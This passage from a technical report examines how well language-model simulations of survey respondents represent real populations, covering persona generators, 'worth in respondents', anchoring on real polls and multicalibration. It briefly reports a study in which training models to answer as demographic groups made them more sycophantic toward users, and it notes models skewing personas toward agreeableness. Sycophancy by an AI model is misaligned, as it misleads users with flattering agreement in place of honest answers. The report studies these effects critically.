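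Testers can check statistically whether a combination of attributes has an effect beyond those of the separate attributes, but the result depends on counting the data correctly. Herlihy and colleagues examined five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, the systems' errors seemed to depend on specific combinations of race and gender. After they averaged each speaker's recordings, race and gender still mattered, but there was no longer clear evidence of a combined effect. They note that this doesn't prove there is no such effect. A test in which the same few deaf parents answer hundreds of questions could mislead in the same way if the answers were treated as independent.

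The regression also requires data on each respondent's attributes. If the survey didn't record deafness, borrowing information from other groups won't reveal an error that affects only deaf people. Multicalibration requires predictions to be right on average in every one of a large set of overlapping groups. This removes the need to test groups one by one, but someone still has to define the set.

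### Who drops out of a fixed list

A study from August 2026 shows how many people a reasonable list can leave out. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained and prompted four open models to answer as 13 American groups. They wanted to know whether this also changed how readily the models agreed with users. The groups came from the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled:

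| Attribute | Groups | People dropped or merged |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Democrats, Republicans | Independents joined the party they lean toward; people with no lean dropped out |
| Gender | Men, women | Anyone outside the survey's two categories dropped out |
| Education | Three levels | Merged from six |
| Income | Three levels | Merged from five |
| Marital status | Married or partnered, previously married, never married | Divorced, separated and widowed people became one group |

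Each group on the list is defined by a single attribute, so the list includes Democrats and women but not Democratic women. By the counting rule above, the five attributes allow 575 groups even after the merging, so the list contains 2 percent of them.

Zhao and colleagues made these choices for a practical reason. They used a question for a group only if more than 30 of its members had answered it, and larger categories gave a more reliable majority answer. But larger categories can also hide errors. If a model overstated widowed people's support for easier divorce and understated divorced people's by the same amount, the result for "previously married" might look perfect.

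The training data also left out many views. For each question, it labelled a group's most common answer as right and all the others as wrong, however many members had chosen them. Training also skipped questions on which all the groups for an attribute had the same most common answer, even if the minorities within them were very different. This suited the study's aim of making a model take a group's typical position, and the researchers say explicitly that it doesn't measure the spread of opinion within a group. They also acknowledge that some people fit none of the 13 groups.

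Even among the groups on the list, the most effective training method widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups for all five attributes, although the models matched every group's most common answers more often than before. For politics, gender and marital status, the widening was too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The match improved by about 6 percentage points more for women than for men, although both had the same amount of training data. Because each model was trained only once per group, chance in the training could explain part of the difference.

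### Covering the range of views

Group coverage requires real answers from every group in the family. Support coverage, which needs much less data, is the extent to which a simulated population reaches the range of possible views, however rare each view is. The term comes from statistics, where the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) made support coverage the main goal of a system at Google DeepMind. They argue that someone testing a product or imagining reactions to a future technology may need to hear from unusual people more than from a realistic number of average ones.

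A simulator can have full coverage of one kind and none of the other. For example, a simulator that spreads its answers evenly over the options for every group, like Simulator D in the first example, has full support coverage but is wrong about every group whose answers are not evenly spread.

In the DeepMind system, a user supplies a short description of a group, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London". A language model expands it and proposes diversity axes, usually two or three ways people might differ, such as budget and dietary preferences. It also writes questions that measure each axis on a five-point scale. A program called a persona generator then works in two stages. It first assigns each simulated person, or persona, a position on the axes, taking the whole population into account so that the personas don't cluster. It then writes a full description of each persona, which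 it can do for all of them in parallel.

To score the population, another part of the system has a language model answer the questions as each persona. Averaging a persona's answers on each axis gives its position, so a population becomes a set of points in a space with two or three dimensions. Six measures describe how well the points fill that space:

| Measure | What it captures | Better when |
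|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the space close to at least one persona | Higher |
| Convex hull volume | Size of the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points | Higher |
| Average distance | How far apart pairs of personas are | Higher |
| Minimum distance | Whether any two personas are nearly the same | Higher |
| Dispersion | Radius of the largest empty region | Lower |
| KL divergence | Difference from an even spread | Lower |

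No single measure is enough. For example, a few extreme personas at the corners would give a large convex hull with nobody in the middle.

To measure coverage, the system draws 10,000 random points and counts how many lie within a distance r of at least one persona. It sets r so that the same number of personas, spread evenly, would cover at least 99 percent of the space. For example, on a single axis from 1 to 5, four personas at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 cover everything with r = 0.5. If they were instead at 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, as a language model biased toward agreement might place them, they would cover only 2.5 to 5, or 62.5 percent of the axis.

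The researchers improved the generator with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. It started from three hand-written generators and ran for 500 rounds, in ten separate populations of programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed changes to the code, each new version generated 25 personas for a batch of questionnaires, and AlphaEvolve chose which versions to keep based on the six measures. About every 100 rounds, copies of programs from the best populations replaced the worst populations. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma 3 27B, the model that wrote and played the personas. Running the finished generator on a new subject takes little computation.

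On ten questionnaires left out of the search, the best generator covered 82 percent of the space with 25 personas. The best of four other methods covered 73 percent, and personas given only a name covered 44 percent. The held-out questionnaires ranged from nomadic values in Mongolia to job losses from advanced AI in 2035. They happened to be easier than the other questionnaires, where the generator covered 72 percent. With 100 personas, coverage fell to 59 percent. This drop doesn't mean that the larger population reached fewer views, because the radius r shrinks as the number of personas grows, which makes the test stricter. The volume of the convex hull nearly doubled.

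Comparing personas with people is more informative than measuring how much of an abstract space they fill. Paglieri and colleagues had 100 personas from their generator take the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test, and compared them with 1,000 people who had taken it. The personas covered 62.9 percent of the human range, and 98 percent of them fell within it. A separate sample of people, scored in the same way, covered 91.1 percent, so the generated personas covered roughly two thirds as much as real people did. Personas drawn from a large collection that follows US demographic statistics covered 51.5 percent, and personas with only a name covered 28.1 percent.

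The generator's personas also came closer to the human distribution of personalities, with a KL divergence of 0.99, compared with 3.00 for the demographic collection. Aiming for variety can therefore make a population more realistic when the alternative is a model that makes everyone agreeable. But variety helps here because personality traits vary widely in the general public. If 95 percent of people answer a question the same way, spreading personas evenly across the answers would make the distribution less realistic. The human data also came from people who took personality tests online, and they may not resemble the public.

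### Views that lie off the axes

The main objection to these results is that coverage measures only differences along the axes, and a model generated the axes. For a questionnaire on cochlear implants, it might generate one axis for trust in doctors and another for enthusiasm for new technology. Personas could cover every combination of the two even if none of them was deaf or regarded deafness as a culture. Coverage would be 100 percent, but the view that has driven much of the dispute over the implants would be missing. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that the true range of human attitudes is unknown and that they measure coverage only within the fixed axes.

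The personality test avoids part of this problem because psychologists chose its five traits. It shows that the generator can spread people along axes it is given, but not that a model will propose the right axes for a new subject.

The score is also partly circular. The generator assigns each persona a position on an axis, and the questionnaire then measures that position. In one example from the paper, an unemployed electrician's description includes his score of 0.91 for seeing advanced AI as a threat. A model that is given this description and then answers questions about the threat of AI is largely repeating the position the generator assigned.

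Two tests that did not use such questionnaires give the method more independent support. Personas reacted to the default plans of an imaginary meal service and an imaginary relocation assistant, and another model listed the problems they raised. The generator's personas found 77 percent of the problems on the combined list for the meal service and 79 percent for the relocation assistant. They mentioned limited space in shared refrigerators and older people who order by landline, among other problems. These scores were only 3 and 5 points higher than those of a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to produce diverse people. The combined list contained only problems that some simulated person had raised. If no method produced a deaf customer who couldn't use a telephone helpline, for example, missing that problem would not lower any method's score.

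One remedy is to let people outside the system propose axes, including members of groups that the designers don't know well. Another is to compare the personas' free-text answers with those of real people and look for views that no persona expressed. Both would reveal missing axes, but neither could show that none remain.

Paglieri and colleagues also claim that once a population covers the full support, a user can resample it to match any target distribution. This is correct in principle. If a share p(x) of the personas hold view x and the real share is q(x), weighting each of those personas by q(x)/p(x) produces the right distribution. For example, if a quarter of the personas choose each of four options and the real shares are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the weights are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6.

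However, the formula requires q(x), which is what the user wants to find out when nobody has surveyed the group. It also requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is, because reweighting the personas can't add a view that none of them holds. On the personality test, more than a third of the human range had no persona nearby.

Matching the axes doesn't guarantee correct answers to other questions either. Suppose that deaf parents divide evenly between low and high trust in doctors, and a user reweights a population of hearing personas to match. These are invented figures for the share who favor implants:

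| | Low trust | High trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing personas | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Deaf parents | 15% | 45% | 30% |

After reweighting, trust in doctors is exactly right and support for implants is still 45 points too high.

Large weights also reduce the effective size of the population, which is (Σw)² / Σw² for weights w. If 90 percent of a real group holds views that only 5 of 100 personas express, those 5 must carry 90 percent of the weight, and the population is then about as informative as 6 equally weighted personas. Generating more personas with those views would solve this, but the user would first have to learn from real people that the group holds them.

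## Combining simulated groups with answers from real people

A researcher with a simulator and money for a few interviews needs to know how many interviews the simulator can save, and she can't work that out from an error of 0.02 on some distance scale. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead expresses a simulator's accuracy as a number of respondents. It defines a simulator as worth r respondents if its forecasts are as accurate, on average, as the results from r randomly chosen members of the population.

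Finding r starts with the error of a real sample. Suppose a share θₖ of the population would choose option k. A single random respondent picks one option, which is like forecasting 100 percent for that option and nothing for the others. The expected squared error of such a forecast, added up over the options, is

V = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ)

Averaging the answers of n random respondents reduces this to V/n. The simulator predicts a share cₖ for each option, so its squared error is G = Σ (cₖ − θₖ)². It is worth r respondents when G = V/r, which gives

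r = V / G

Bang and colleagues average V and G over many questions before dividing, because even a poor simulator is right on some questions by luck.

In the invented implant question from the first section, the real shares were 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, so V = 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.70. Simulator A was off by 0.20 on two options, so its G is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and it is worth 0.70 / 0.08, or about 9 respondents. Simulator B is worth the same as A because squared error, like total variation, ignores the order of the options. Simulator C, which gave every deaf parent the same mild opinion, has a G of 0.70 and is worth one respondent. Simulator D, which spread its answers evenly across the options, is worth 14, so a worth of 9 doesn't show skill on this question.

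### Adding a simulator to a real sample

Suppose the researcher interviews n people and averages their result with the simulator's forecast, giving the interviews a weight of a and the forecast 1 − a. If she chose the people independently of the simulator, their sampling error is as likely to offset the simulator's error as to add to it. The expected squared error of the mixture is then

a²V/n + (1 − a)²V/r

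This is smallest when a/n = (1 − a)/r, or a = n/(n + r). Putting that weight back into the formula gives

(nV + rV) / (n + r)² = V / (n + r)

which is the error of n + r random respondents. The researcher can therefore count the forecast as r extra people. Twenty interviews and a simulator worth 23 are together as good as 43 interviews.

She has to estimate r from other surveys, but the method can still help when the estimate is wrong. On average, any weight up to twice the right one gives a smaller error than the interviews alone, and three times the right weight raises the squared error by at most 12.5 percent. Bang and colleagues estimated r for sixteen simulators on eight sets of questions, each time using other questions. The estimates ranged from 0.07 to 2.03 times the true value, yet adding the simulator improved on the interviews alone in all 128 cases, whether there were 5, 20 or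 100 interviews.

These guarantees hold over a set of questions, but on a single question, adding the simulator can make the estimate worse. In the earlier invented example, 30 percent of deaf parents favored implants, and a simulator that added up the separate effects of deafness and parenthood predicted 50 percent. On that question, the simulator is worth 0.42 / 0.08, or about 5 respondents. A researcher who had interviewed 19 deaf parents and counted the simulator as 23 more would typically be off by 12 points, compared with 10.5 points from her interviews alone.

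### Old surveys and new polls

Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models from six developers, ranging from open models with 7 billion parameters to the leading GPT and Claude models. Each model received a question and a description of a population, then estimated, without web search, the percentage of people who would choose each option. For the three smallest models, the researchers instead used the rescaled probabilities of the answer letters. The 961 older questions came from seven survey programs, and the 250 new ones came from nine pollsters in nine countries. The pollsters began asking the new questions between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after all the models had been trained.

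| Forecast | Worth on older questions | Worth on new polls |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 4 | 5 |
| Another population's real answer to the same question | 10 | 17 |
| OLMo 3 7B, the weakest model | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model | 23 | 49 |
| All sixteen models combined | 25 | 50 |

The real answer from another population beat all five open models on the older questions, but it was available for only 24 of the new ones.

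New polls matter because models may have memorized the older results, which were public. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the widely cited General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programs. GPT-6 Astra was worth 56 on the same 21 questions. Memorization is the most likely explanation for the 345, though 21 questions is a small sample. Memorization doesn't explain which models do best overall, since the models ranked almost the same on the new polls as on the older surveys (rank correlation 0.98).

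The new questions may have been easier to predict, so the models' higher worth on new polls doesn't mean that they forecast the future better than they recalled the past. About 60 percent of the new questions went to Americans, and most of the rest to people in other rich, English-speaking countries. Repeated questions were also easier, as in Imam's tests. In a related set of weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one report and 28 on those that appeared once.

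The best model was worth only 17 respondents on both Afrobarometer, which surveys African countries, and its Latin American counterpart, Latinobarómetro, compared with 79 on the American Pew questions. Limited training data probably explains part of the difference. Within the older surveys, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and a user can't tell in advance whether a new question belongs to that tenth.

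An earlier paper, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025), defines worth differently. It builds confidence intervals from k simulated answers, and the model's worth is the largest k at which such intervals still contain the real value about as often as they should. Suppose the real share is 40 percent and the simulated share is 60. An interval from five simulated answers is wide enough to include 40 percent, but one from a thousand is too narrow. By this measure, GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents on American opinion questions, while none of eight models was worth much more than 20 at predicting how many schoolchildren would solve a mathematics problem. Bang and colleagues calculate that one version of this definition typically gives about half their own r for the same forecasts, so figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

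Generating more simulated people doesn't help under either definition. When Bang and colleagues had the models answer as sixteen individual personas instead of estimating the shares, Claude Fable 5.2's worth fell from 23 to 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 20 to 16.

### Why sixteen models are barely better than one

Together, the sixteen models were worth 25 respondents on the older questions, even though Bang and colleagues used the real answers to choose the weights. If the models' errors were unrelated, their individual worths would add up to 207 respondents. Adding a second model to a stronger one produced a median gain of 2.7 percent, while running the same model twice and averaging the results gains 1 to 3 percent.

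For two models that are each worth r, the combined worth is

2r / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two models worth 20 each are together worth 40 if ρ is 0, but only 22 if ρ is 0.8. The published figures for the two strongest models allow a rough estimate of ρ. Their average squared distances from the real answers were 0.028 and 0.031, while the distance between them was 0.011. The squared distance between two forecasts equals the sum of their squared errors minus twice the product of the errors, so the average product is (0.028 + 0.031 − 0.011) / 2 = 0.024. Dividing by √(0.028 × 0.031) gives a correlation of about 0.8.

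The two models were thus much closer to each other than to the public. When the best model missed a share by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time. Bang and colleagues suggest that models without web search draw on much the same public record and lack the same information. They calculate that no weighted average of these models without negative weights could be worth more than 31 respondents on the older questions. That limit would also apply to new models whose errors overlap as much, but models that can search the web or were trained on survey data might exceed it.

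Disagreement between models is still a useful warning that an estimate may be wrong. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared estimates from six older or smaller models with survey answers to 60 questions in 12 countries, and counted an estimate as wrong if it was clearly more than 10 points off. When one estimate of a country's share was wrong and another was acceptable, the models disagreed more about the wrong one 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For estimates of the difference between two countries, the figure was 87 percent.

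Disagreement among the models is a better guide to error for differences between countries than for estimates of a single country, partly because the models share errors. Shared errors made up 58 percent of the variance in the models' errors, and about two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country. If all six models overstate support for a policy by 15 points everywhere, they agree with one another but are wrong about each country. The error cancels when a researcher compares two countries.

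Disagreement between models is a much better sign that a result is wrong than agreement is that it is right. When Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most, the share of wrong results among comparisons with a clear verdict fell only from 63.7 percent to 54.8 percent.

### Anchoring on a real result

An error that repeats from one population to the next is useless to someone averaging models, but a single real answer can expose it. Suppose a model predicts that 50 percent of all adults and 62 percent of adults under 30 support a new tax. A poll then finds that 42 percent of all adults do. The simplest correction, an anchor, keeps the real overall result and adds the predicted gap:

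42 + (62 − 50) = 54 percent

If the real figure for people under 30 is 55 percent, the anchored estimate is off by 1 point and the original forecast by 7. The model overstated support by 8 points among all adults and by 7 among people under 30, so subtracting the 8-point error from the forecast for people under 30 makes it 1 point too low.

The anchored forecast's error is the model's error for the group minus its error for everyone. If these two errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ, anchoring multiplies the model's worth by 1 / (2(1 − ρ)). This factor is 2.5 when the correlation is 0.8, but anchoring makes the forecast worse when the correlation is below 0.5.

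Bang and colleagues tried this on 246 questions from five weekly polls by *The Economist* and YouGov, which report results for twenty groups of Americans. Eleven GPT and Claude models predicted the answers of all twenty. Each model's errors for the groups and for the public had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.89, high enough for anchoring to help every time. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.2, in respondents from the group:

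| Forecast for a group | Worth |
|---|---|
| Real overall result, used unchanged for every group | 15 |
| Model alone | 27 |
| Real overall result plus the model's predicted gap | 116 |
| Model with the real overall result in its prompt | 163 |
| The same, plus 25 real members of the group | 186 |

Most of the improvement from 27 to 163 comes from the arithmetic of the anchor. The rest comes from letting the model choose how to use the result, which may help because a fixed gap can be too large when nearly everyone agrees. For example, if 97 percent of the public supports something, no group's support can be 12 points higher.

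The real result accounts for only part of the accuracy, as the first row of the table shows. The researchers trained a statistical model on the question text and real survey data without any simulator, and it was worth only 22 respondents. For broad groups, though, the simulator adds little by itself. Men and women usually answer much like the public, so the overall result alone was worth 179 respondents, compared with 34 for the best model that didn't use that result.

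The method needs a capable model and a suitable prompt. In a second test on Democrats, Republicans and independents, the three smallest open models were worth 3 to 9 respondents when the prompt included the overall result, fewer than the 11 from copying that result for every group. Asking Claude Fable 5.2 about the group and the public in separate requests cut the worth of its anchor from 99 respondents to 65, presumably because its errors on the two no longer matched as closely.

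Real answers to other questions also help, but less. For the public as a whole, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents on the weekly polls. Twelve more models added 1.5 respondents, real results for three other questions from the same poll added 7, and real results for half the poll's questions added 19. The gain was largest when a prompt included a question from the same series, such as the favorability of another politician.

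Some of that gain may come from learning the quirks of a particular poll rather than public opinion. In a comparison on four of the five reports, same-poll results raised the model's worth from 30 to 54, but the same number of results from other pollsters in the same week raised it only to 31. Every poll has quirks of sampling and wording, and a model given answers from one half of a poll can learn quirks that also affect the other half. Its estimates then come closer to the published figures, but not necessarily to what people think.

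Asking real people the target question is better still, when possible. If the budget covers 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and adding the simulator is worth 81 respondents (50 + 31). Asking 100 people half the questions makes the estimates for those questions more accurate, but the simulator has to answer the rest, so the whole questionnaire is worth only 72 respondents.

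Bang and colleagues fixed their procedure, then ran it once on two later weekly polls, from 9 to 16 November 2026. Individual models were worth 12 to 33 respondents, and all eleven together were worth 34. For groups, the models were worth 3.7 to 9.8 times as many respondents when the prompt included the overall result. These results therefore don't depend on choices fitted to the first five polls, but they come from one pollster in one country during an election season.

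### Groups outside the twenty

Pollsters report every week on the demographic and political groups in these tests. The training text must contain thousands of statements about how Democrats or young people differ from the public, and this is the information the anchor takes from the model. Nobody has tested the method on deaf parents, beekeepers or people with lupus, and there is no reason to assume that the figure of 163 applies to them.

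The invented implant example shows how the method could fail. The simulator was already right that about 70 percent of the public favored implants, so a new poll would only confirm it. The anchor for deaf parents would be 70 + (50 − 70) = 50 percent, the same as the original forecast, while the real figure is 30. A poll of the whole public corrects only the errors that the forecast for a group shares with the forecast for everyone else. Here the whole error is in the simulated gap between deaf parents and the public, so only answers from deaf parents can reveal it.

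Anchoring also requires that someone has asked the public the question. And worth covers only single questions, not combinations of opinions.

Even for well-documented groups, the simulator was less accurate than the interviews a pollster already had. The weekly poll includes about 170 Black and 200 Hispanic respondents. When its prompt included the overall result, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as interviews with 103 Black and 118 Hispanic respondents would be.

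### Pilot study, supplement or replacement

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers can already use simulations, with caution, for exploratory work and for pilot studies, which test a design before the main study. They reason that errors do less harm at this stage, since a false lead wastes some effort but the main study with real people will expose it. They see complete studies with simulated people as a later goal, after researchers have dealt with problems such as low diversity and poor performance in unfamiliar settings.

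The measured worths suit pilot studies fairly well. Human pilots are often small, and 23 respondents are enough to show that nearly everyone will choose the same option or that a question divides people. They are too few to plan a study around a small difference, since a share near one half would typically be off by about 10 points. Comparisons may be more reliable than single shares. Anthis and colleagues cite a test by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted 91 percent of the variation in the effects of 70 American experiments, after an adjustment for measurement error. An effect is a difference between two sets of people, so some of the errors the model makes about both sets may cancel, as they do between Zerhoudi's countries. But laypeople's forecasts reached 84 percent on the same measure, and Anthis and colleagues note that simulations did substantially worse for particular groups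 than for whole populations.

The argument that errors do little harm is weaker for exploration. Later work can expose false leads, but it may not reveal views that the simulation left out. If no simulated deaf parent objects to cochlear implants on cultural grounds, the researcher may leave that answer out of the questionnaire, and the main study will then miss it too.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose checks that a simulator should pass before anyone pays for a large human sample. They had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, answer as a man, a woman or an average person and rate on a six-point scale how harmful 160 claims were to specific groups. No model or method passed all the checks.

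One check is looser than the structural consistency that Li and colleagues tested. It requires only that the average person's rating lie between the men's and the women's. Neumann and colleagues tested this on four divisive topics with six of the models and four wordings for the average person, for a total of 96 combinations. Only 12 combinations put the average in between on at least 80 percent of claims. A stricter version requires one fixed mixture of men and women to explain the average on every claim in a topic, and 19 combinations passed it.

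This failure is less serious than it sounds, because a model can fail by simulating men and women as identical. If all three prompts produced the same spread of ratings, the average person's rating would fall between the other two by chance only about a third of the time. The topics were chosen because men and women disagree about them, so erasing that disagreement is still an error, but a different one from incoherence.

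The other check compares the simulated gap between men and women with what people would expect. There should be no gap on whether a circle is round and a clear one on abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations, though some failures were tiny. GPT-4.1, for example, failed on the obvious claims with a gap of only 0.12 points on the six-point scale. Errors on divisive topics were much larger. Compared with a small human survey, GPT-5 mini's simulated women rated abortion claims 1.89 points too low relative to its simulated men. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ratings of 40 claims fixed the gaps between men and women but not the model's consistency.

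These results are strong evidence against using such models by themselves to compare groups, as is the low worth of unaided models for groups. They aren't evidence against anchoring, because Neumann and colleagues gave the models no real overall result to start from. They also prompted each persona separately, which weakened the anchor in the tests by Bang and colleagues. The models were older, and nobody has run these checks on the newest ones. The two camps partly agree, since Neumann and colleagues accept that the weaker consistency check might be enough for exploratory research.

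Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, take the position their title states. They use prediction-powered inference, which requires a survey and a much larger file, such as census data, that records people's characteristics but not their opinions. A model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The estimate is

average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

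For example, suppose the predictions average 55 percent in the census file and 54 percent among the survey's respondents, whose real answers average 49 percent. The correction is −5 points, so the estimate is 50 percent. If the survey and the file represent the same population, any constant bias in the model cancels, so a bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The gains are modest. On 83 questions about opinions and health, statistical models trained on earlier survey data added the equivalent of 7 to 12 percent more respondents. The best language models added 2.6 to 2.8 percent, although those tested were small or inexpensive and are no longer current. *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing* (Jiang and Liu, 2026) instead trains a correction on human answers and applies it to a model's repeated answers. This cut the error in predicting a population's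 average response by up to 58 percent, but it doesn't offer the same protection against bias.

For large surveys, prediction-powered inference helps more than counting a simulator as extra respondents. A gain of 2.8 percent on the 3,544 respondents of the General Social Survey is equivalent to adding about 99 people, while counting the simulator as extra respondents adds the same r however large the survey is. For a small group, counting the simulator adds more. With 19 deaf parents, a 2.8 percent gain is equivalent to half a respondent, and Wei and Zhu warn that corrections from such small samples are unstable. Counting the simulator as 27 more deaf parents would seem to more than double the sample, but 27 is an average over groups that pollsters already know well, and 19 interviews are too few to check whether it holds for deaf parents.

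## Guarantees for groups that nobody listed

Nobody can test every possible group separately, but computer scientists have proved two kinds of guarantee that hold for a very large number of groups at once. Multicalibration limits how wrong a forecast can be for any group in a large family. Justified representation, which comes from the mathematics of voting, prevents a short list of statements from leaving out any large set of people who agree with one another. Both ideas were developed outside survey simulation, and their proofs apply to it only in part.

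### Accurate for every group in a family

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. In the paper's example, a bank uses a program to predict who will repay a mortgage. If few people in some community can repay, the program might give every member the same low probability, which is right on average but too low for the members who would repay.

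Each person i has a true probability pᵢ of some outcome, such as answering yes, and the program predicts xᵢ. The family C is a collection of groups, which may overlap. A simple computation on recorded data must settle who belongs to each group. For example, C could contain every group that a combination of up to four recorded attributes defines. The weaker form of the condition, multiaccuracy, requires for every group S in C that

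|average of (xᵢ − pᵢ) over S| ≤ α

where α is the error the user will tolerate. Multicalibration applies the same test to smaller sets, namely the members of S who received the same prediction. To see why this matters, suppose every member of a group has an even chance of saying yes, and a program predicts a certain yes for half of them and a certain no for the rest. The group's average is right, but every prediction is wrong. The definition exempts a small part of each group, because some predictions apply to too few people to check.

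The algorithm that achieves this is short:

1. Predict 50 percent for everyone.
2. Search the family for a set of people whose average prediction differs from their real answers by more than α.
3. Shift the predictions for those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such set is left.

The next table applies the multiaccuracy version to the earlier invented figures on implants. It assumes that the survey has equal numbers of people in the four columns and that the family consists of two overlapping groups, deaf people and parents.

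| | Hearing, no children | Hearing parents | Deaf, no children | Deaf parents | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real share in favor | 60 | 80 | 50 | 30 | |
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 350 |
| Lower deaf people by 10 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 300 |
| Raise parents by 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 250 |
| Lower deaf people by 5 | 50 | 60 | 35 | 45 | 237.5 |
| Where the corrections settle | 50 | 63.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 233.3 |

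Only 40 percent of deaf people actually favor implants, so the first correction lowers their predictions by 10 points. The average prediction for parents is then 45 percent, but the real figure is 55, so the next correction raises their predictions by 10 points. Deaf parents belong to both groups, so this partly undoes the first correction, and the algorithm has to correct the predictions for deaf people again. The corrections shrink until both groups have the right average. But the prediction for deaf parents is then 46.7 percent, when only 30 percent of them favor implants.

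The full algorithm predicts deaf parents correctly. After it lowers the prediction for deaf people to 40, only hearing parents still have a prediction of 50, so it raises theirs to 80. The parents at 40 are all deaf, and it lowers their prediction to 30. It then returns the prediction for other deaf people to 50. Nobody had listed deaf parents as a group, but the survey had recorded both features, and the predictions separated the people who have both. Hearing people without children belong to neither group in the family, so the algorithm never checks them and their prediction stays 10 points too low.

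The algorithm stops because each correction lowers the average squared error. A correction of size d to a share s of the population lowers it by s × d². The first correction in the table shifts half the people by 10 points, so the error falls by 0.5 × 10² = 50. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error starts at no more than 0.25 and can't go below zero. If the tolerance is α and every group makes up at least a share γ of the population, the algorithm makes at most 0.25 / (α²γ) corrections. For a tolerance of 5 points and a smallest group of 1 percent, that limit is 10,000, however many groups the family contains. This assumes exact averages and the multiaccuracy version. Noisy averages and the smaller sets in the full version raise the limit, but it still doesn't depend on the number of groups.

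The algorithm can also start from an existing set of predictions, such as a language model's forecasts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that correcting them lowers overall accuracy very slightly at most, and that large corrections improve it. Predictions for some people may still get worse along the way. In the table, the prediction for deaf people without children was exactly right at the start, but the first correction made it wrong by 10 points.

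### What the guarantee costs

The algorithm needs real answers to compare with its predictions, but the number of respondents needed per group grows slowly with the number of groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 1,500 respondents in each of 40 groups are enough to keep every group's sampling error below 5 points with 95 percent confidence. Less than three times as many, about 4,000 per group, are enough for the 9,765,624 groups that ten attributes define.

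The sample must be large mainly because each group needs 4,000 people. If the smallest group makes up 1 percent of the population, a random sample needs about 400,000 people. Including 4,000 deaf people takes a sample of about a million. A multicalibrated forecast therefore has a minimum group size, and its guarantee does not cover smaller groups.

In the full version, earlier corrections affect which people share a prediction. Those corrections depend on the same survey answers used to check the predictions, so the predictions for a set of people can look right or wrong by chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a technique from differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the output. This lets the algorithm reuse one sample for all its corrections.

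*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how the number of respondents needed grows with the accuracy required. Calibration without any groups takes on the order of 1/ε² respondents for an error of ε. Multicalibration takes on the order of 1/ε³ when the family of groups can grow as ε shrinks, so halving the error requires eight times as many respondents instead of four. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The result weights each group's error by the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weaker for small groups. Deaf people make up 3.8 of every 1,000 people, so an ε of 0.001 still permits an error of 26 percentage points for them.

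Someone must also search the family for groups whose predictions are wrong. A computer can try ten million groups one by one, but not the hundreds of billions that are possible when descriptions may contain "or". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding the wrong predictions is as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that fits data well when none fits perfectly. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient search method works for every family.

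### Groups chosen after the answers are known

No amount of data or computing would extend the guarantee to every conceivable group. Suppose a simulator predicts that 30 percent of 1,000 deaf parents favor implants, and 300 of them do. The forecast is exactly right for the whole group, but someone could then pick out those 300 parents as a group of their own. The simulator gave them a 30 percent chance of favoring implants, and all of them did. To be accurate for that group too, it would have had to identify every supporter in advance.

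Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A forecaster gives city A an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20 percent chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A objects that the forecast was too gloomy for her two sunny days, which were as sunny as B's. But nobody could have identified those days in advance.

In a survey, this mistake can be harder to spot because the description of the chosen group may sound reasonable. With 19 deaf parents and a few dozen recorded facts about each, some combination of facts, perhaps being left-handed and born in the spring, will pick out mostly supporters by luck. Surveying new respondents can show whether the difference is real. If left-handed parents born in the spring still stand out, they belong in the family. If the difference vanishes, the simulator had no real difference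 to reproduce. A user may ask about any group, but a guarantee can cover only groups that someone could have identified from the recorded data before seeing the answers.

### More than two possible answers

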